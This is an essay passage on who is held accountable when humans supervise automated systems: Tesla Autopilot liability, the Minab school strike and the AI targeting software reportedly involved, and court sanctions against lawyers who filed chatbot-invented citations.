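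The threat of liability can give operators a reason to pay attention, but that justifies liability only for conduct they can change. Suppose a safety driver who does her best misses one hazard in ten, while one who watches television misses six in ten. If every miss is punished, the careful driver can avoid punishment for her remaining errors only by leaving the job. Punishing drivers for watching television instead would keep the incentive to pay attention without penalizing her. Britain's legal shield for people in self-driving cars follows similar reasoning, since they must still respond to a proper request to take over.

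McGee's case also suggests that liability has limited power to deter. He was already exposed to the full legal consequences of a crash, as well as to the risk of dying in one, and he still ignored warning after warning. Locking him out of Autopilot for a week might have done more. (Drivers whom the threat of liability does deter never appear in court, so his case can't show that the threat is useless.)

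A jury can hold the operator liable without excusing the company. This jury assigned two-thirds of the compensatory damages to McGee, so the verdict did not make Tesla a general insurer against reckless driving, which the Chamber rightly opposes. The Chamber's objection to the punitive damages is stronger. They were almost five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, and a manufacturer would struggle to predict a penalty that large when deciding which features to offer.

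### Data that would show how common misplaced blame is

Famous accidents are not a representative sample. To learn who is usually blamed and who pays, researchers would need to start from a full list of serious failures in supervised systems, including those that never reached a newspaper or a court. Part of such a list exists for American roads, because since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. However, the reports do not follow what later happened to the people and companies involved.

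For each failure, independent experts would judge whether the operator had a reasonable chance to prevent the harm, given her warning time, workload and training, and whether the controls worked. They should not know who was blamed, because a conviction could bias their judgement. They would also need to judge what the company could have done earlier. Other researchers would record the consequences for each party, including prosecutions, dismissals, lost licences, damages and settlements.

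Suppose the experts reviewed 500 failures and decided that the operator had no reasonable chance of preventing the harm in 100 of them. Misplaced blame would be common if 40 of those 100 operators had lost their jobs or faced charges, but if only two had, Elish's cases would be exceptions. If the operators in the other 400 failures, who did have a reasonable chance, were punished no more often than those 100, employers and courts would be failing to distinguish between the two groups.

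Employers' disciplinary files would be essential, because an overseer like Amira is more likely to lose her job than to stand trial. These files are usually private and many settlements are confidential, so a regulator would probably have to require companies to disclose them, perhaps without names. To learn designers' motives, which even complete records would not reveal, researchers could compare companies' internal reasons for keeping a human in the system with the time and powers they gave that person.

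## Whether human approval leads to accountability after harm

Advocates of human control want there to be a person who approved the system's action, or set its limits, and who can fairly be asked to explain what happened. Critics reply that having such a person is not enough for accountability. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum with power over that person, and putting a human in the loop does not create one. Disciplinary files, for example, stay private because few outsiders have the power to demand them.

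Two recent cases test the objection. Judges have repeatedly punished lawyers for filing court papers that cite cases a chatbot invented. A missile strike on a school in Iran killed more than 150 people, and nearly eight months later the US defence secretary was still saying the investigation was unfinished. In both cases people could have checked, but only the lawyers had to explain themselves to someone outside their own organisation who could punish them.

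### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. It has identified all 157, according to an Associated Press passage quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Of these, 123 were children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, and Iranian state media reported 168.

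The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran is not known to have. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once belonged to it. But by 2018 the school no longer looked like a military building. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes satellite images from 2017 and 2018 in which the walls and grounds are painted like those of other schools nearby. Later images, taken on school days, show people outside the entrances.

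American officials have conceded little of this in public. President Trump first blamed Iran. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026)). By September the administration had still not directly accepted blame or released its findings (Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026)).

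Most of what is known about the cause comes from news reports, many of them based on unnamed officials. *The New York Times* reported in March that Central Command had relied on an out-of-date entry in a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which showed the building as part of the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

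Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. These reports are consistent, but they are weaker evidence than the documents would be, because they may share sources and an official who leaks can have reasons to shift blame to another office.

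### Whether AI made a difference

The software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the American military find and select targets. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Maven had Anthropic's Claude model built into it and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not establish that Maven suggested the school.

People who doubt that AI mattered can point to the database, which dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual input, and should have been replaced by an automated system years ago. An officer working with paper maps and the same database entry would have aimed at the same building. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that more automation would help, because software could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and flag a school for human review.

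The opposing argument is that analysts may lack the time and attention to check each target. If checking one target's history takes an analyst an hour, checking a thousand would take 42 analysts about 24 hours without a break. A military that has cut such staff may rely on the software's confidence instead. But Central Command reviewed targets before the war began, so a first-day total is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on this target.

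Both explanations could be true. The old entry could have caused the mistake, and reliance on software could have removed a chance to catch it. Investigators could check by finding out who last looked at a recent image of the school and what the system showed the officer who approved the strike.

Both explanations involve human decisions. According to The Decoder, American doctrine has commanders decide whether to strike and requires them to distinguish civilian from military objects. An optional step called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. "Overreliance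 on AI" also describes something people did, so if the phrase is accurate, investigators should identify whoever decided how much checking the software could replace.

### Negligence, recklessness and intent

Lawyers who have written about Minab mostly agree that somebody failed to take proper care. They disagree about whether this was a crime.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. That would be a breach by the United States, whoever made the mistake. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, sets out questions for the investigators and notes that people have also asked why Iran put a school next to a military base. That question is fair, but a breach by Iran would not release the United States from its duty to verify the target.

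A failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that it can be evidence of one, because a gross failure to verify a target may show that the people responsible knew of the danger or consciously accepted it. The institute thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue otherwise. Lawfare says more cautiously that individuals may be guilty if they were reckless enough.

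The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, reached a firmer conclusion in September, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". Anzalone also writes that the United States intentionally targeted the building, meaning that the missile hit what its users had aimed at. They may still have believed that the building was a naval facility.

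The mission's finding concerns a state, not an individual defendant, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. A prosecutor would have to prove what one person had in mind, and here the relevant knowledge may have been divided among several people. The analyst knew that the site had changed, the database's managers knew that entries went out of date, and the commander may have known neither. If so, no one consciously risked hitting a school, even though the organisation as a whole had enough information to recognise the risk. The Asser Institute's inference is strongest against anyone who knew how unreliable the entries were and still approved strikes based on them.

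American military law offers a lesser charge, though only the American military can bring it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, as quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), suggests that the facts may not meet the wilfulness standard in the International Criminal Court's statute. It recommends a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor would need to prove that an officer had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school. This fits the reported facts better than a war crimes charge or command responsibility, which requires a crime by a subordinate.

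The legal debate continued in November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) considered American accountability under the laws of war in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. A breach by the state would be easier to establish than an individual's guilt, but holding the state accountable would still require a body willing and able to enforce the law.

### Who has asked for an answer

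The International Criminal Court is unlikely to hear a case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it and the United States can veto a referral by the Security Council. The families are also unlikely to succeed in American courts, because American law bars most claims for damages that arise from combat.

That leaves the Pentagon's investigation of itself. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources in reporting that leaders had held off on ordering the usual intelligence review and that the inquiry had sat with a military command for months. Just Security points out that this kind of administrative inquiry is not a criminal investigation, although investigators should refer the matter at once if they find signs of a crime. Its interviews suggest that commanders can affect how far an inquiry goes by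 signaling what deserves attention.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the findings had been nearly complete for months and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold them until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Five days later, a reporter asked Hegseth what he would say to the families. He replied that the investigation was still going on and that "when it's time to release it, we will" (Rupar, 2026). By then the Pentagon had announced no discipline, prosecution or compensation.

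The United Nations mission can question and judge, but it cannot compel or punish. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply. The State Department later said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

Congress has more power and has used some of it. Six Democratic senators asked for an explanation in March, and lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In June senators of both parties put a penalty into the annual defence bill that would limit Hegseth's office to 25% of its travel budget until he submits unredacted investigations of several strikes, including Minab, with their supporting documents (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The limit binds him only if the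 bill becomes law. In September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth, which mentions that the Minab strike followed Hegseth's move to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements.

The Republicans then lost ground in the elections. Brest (2026), in *Hegseth after GOP midterm losses*, describes Hegseth's message to Democrats who wanted more oversight as defiant. If Democrats chair the relevant committees from January, they can subpoena the report without waiting for the defence bill.

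The American military has accounted for such a mistake before. In October 2015 one of its aircrews mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building that the Taliban had seized, and attacked it, killing 42 people. Within seven months Central Command published a long, redacted report and announced discipline for 16 people, including a general. It also made small payments to the families. Nobody faced criminal charges, and the medical charity that ran the hospital objected that the military had judged itself, but the families did learn how the attack had happened.

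### What a lawyer's signature commits her to

Lawyers who use AI to write a brief are in the loop, because nothing reaches the court until one of them signs it. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", she believes its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. That inquiry must include checking whether the cases the brief cites exist.

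The best-known breach arose from a passenger's claim that a serving cart had hurt his knee on an Avianca flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it made up several. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. Avianca's lawyers told the judge they could not find the cases, and he ordered copies. Schwartz and LoDuca filed texts that ChatGPT had also invented.

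In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to each real judge the chatbot had named as author of a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool. He faulted LoDuca for signing without reading any of the cases, and both lawyers for standing by the citations after others had questioned them.

LoDuca had the same duty even though he had not used the chatbot. A federal judge in Wyoming applied the same principle in 2025 to three lawyers suing Walmart. One had used his firm's AI tool, and eight of the nine cases it gave him did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined the other two $1,000 each because they had let their signatures go on the document without reading it.

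Rule 11 also requires a court that imposes a sanction to hold a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by one of its lawyers, unless the circumstances are exceptional. In a 2025 insurance dispute in California, a retired judge supervising the evidence found a brief from two large firms persuasive until he looked up the authorities it cited. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100 and chose not to punish any individual lawyer.

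Breaches usually come to light when an opponent or a judge searches for a cited case and cannot find it. The search takes little effort, but someone has to do it. When a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in 2025 for a brief full of invented quotations, it refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the problem.

Penalties include warnings, fines, compulsory training, payment of the opponent's costs, removal from the case and referral to the body that licenses lawyers. England's High Court said in 2025 that it could also start contempt proceedings, or refer a lawyer to the police if she had deliberately submitted false material.

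### Whether the sanctions deter

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on invented material. It passed 500 cases in late 2025. He said that about two new cases a week were arriving before spring 2025, and two or three a day some months later.

In July 2025, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer cases to cite. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar, and required them to show her order to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases.

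Rising totals are poor evidence about whether penalties deter, however, because far more people now draft with AI. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in a month and ten contain invented cases. A year later they file 10,000 in a month and 50 contain invented cases. The number of bad briefs has risen fivefold, but the rate has halved. Opponents have also learned to check for invented cases, which raises the count even if filers' behaviour doesn't change. Many of the people in the database were representing themselves, and they have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of earlier penalties.

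A better test would check every citation in random samples of lawyers' briefs from before and after a well-publicised sanction. Sanctions have not stopped the practice, but without such a test we cannot conclude that they have failed to reduce it. Accountability has purposes besides deterrence. In each of these cases the court corrected the record, and someone had to explain in public why she had signed.

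### Why one forum works and the other does not

The two cases differ in far more than the presence of a judge.

| | The strike on Minab | AI-invented citations |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | The military holds the target file, the images and the software's records | The brief is normally public, and anyone with a legal database can check it |
| Independence of the judge | The military is investigating itself | The judge does not work for the lawyer or her firm |
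| Clarity of the duty | "Feasible" precautions depend on the time and information available | The cited case must exist and support the argument |
| Power to punish | Military courts and commanders have it, while the United Nations mission does not | The judge can impose a penalty in the same proceedings |

Generalising from the lawyers' cases requires caution because they are easy to decide. The evidence is not secret, and the person at fault signed her name. Courts have much less to go on with most supervised systems. For example, Jonas, the caseworker who approved the stop to Leila's housing benefit, made a mistake that only someone with Leila's payroll records could see.

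A related episode comes closer to isolating the effect of the forum. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. After the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee made inquiries, they explained that their staff had drafted the rulings with AI and that the drafts had skipped the usual checks. Both judges had signed, as LoDuca had, the evidence was public, and their duty to check was at least as clear as a lawyer's. But Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and no one was in a position to fine them. Instead, each wrote a letter and tightened the rules in his own chambers.

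Kunduz shows that a forum can do some good without being independent, since the military judged itself there and still published an account. Its leaders in 2015 were willing to publish, but no control over a weapon can guarantee that later leaders will be.

### Remedies and the case for secrecy

Most proposals for cases like Minab would reduce the military's discretion over what happens after a strike. The least controversial is to preserve the records. For a strike planned with software, these would include the target's database entry, the date of the image behind it, the system's recommendation, who approved the target, and how long that person had it on screen. Security is a weak objection because records can be preserved without being disclosed. Cost and speed are stronger objections, but a system that can generate 1,000 targets in a day can presumably also record how it generated them.

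Independent investigation meets more resistance. Officers argue that outsiders lack security clearances and don't understand targeting. An inspector general with cleared staff, or investigators from outside the command that launched the strike, would answer many of these objections, although they would still belong to the same government. They could also decide whether to refer a case for prosecution, instead of the commander whose operation is in question.

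Publishing a full report poses the most serious security problem because it could reveal how the United States collects intelligence. An enemy who learned which checks the targeting software performs could disguise a headquarters as a school. Witnesses may also speak more frankly to investigators if they expect confidentiality. These are reasons to remove passages, as the military did with the Kunduz report, but not to withhold the basic finding, especially when newspapers have already described the old database and the missed note. If Bloomberg's sources are right that the delay was timed to an election, it was not meant to protect intelligence.

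Reporting to Congress avoids part of the problem, because its members can read classified documents in private. The Senate's provision asks Hegseth to give Congress the unredacted investigations but does not require him to publish them. American law already requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on civilian casualties every year, but a yearly total does not explain what happened in a particular strike. A deadline for reporting each serious incident would help more, provided that missing it had consequences. This remedy is politically weak, however, because a majority that supports the president may not want to read the reports.

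Compensation needs the least disclosure. The military could pay the families without naming an officer or admitting a crime, as it did after Kunduz, and Crootof's proposed war torts would give families a right to such payments. Some officials would object to sending money to an enemy country during or soon after a war, but the military could pay through a neutral organisation. But payment alone would not give the families an explanation, which only the Pentagon can provide.

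### What the outcome in Minab would show

Defenders of the chain of command predict that a military with clear lines of authority will find out who failed and act on it. Their position would gain support if the Pentagon published its findings in reasonable detail, traced the mistake to particular decisions and disciplined the people who made them, including senior ones. The delay would still weaken the defenders' case, but Kunduz would look less like an exception.

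If the findings come out only because Congress subpoenas them or cuts Hegseth's travel budget, critics will have the stronger argument. Humans approved the strike, but it would have taken an outside body with power over the Pentagon to make them answer for it. Continued silence would strengthen the critics' case further, although one strike in a politically divisive war cannot show what usually happens.

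Disciplining the wrong person would be a different kind of failure. If only a junior officer who trusted the database on the first morning of a war lost her job, Minab would be an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Accountability would require examining the roles of those who left the 2019 note in a separate system, cut the staff who might have found it, and made vetting optional.

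The painted walls in the satellite images make it unlikely that the documents will show careful work at every stage and an error that no reasonable check would have found. If the documents do show this, the case will be a real example of the gap that Matthias and Sparrow described.
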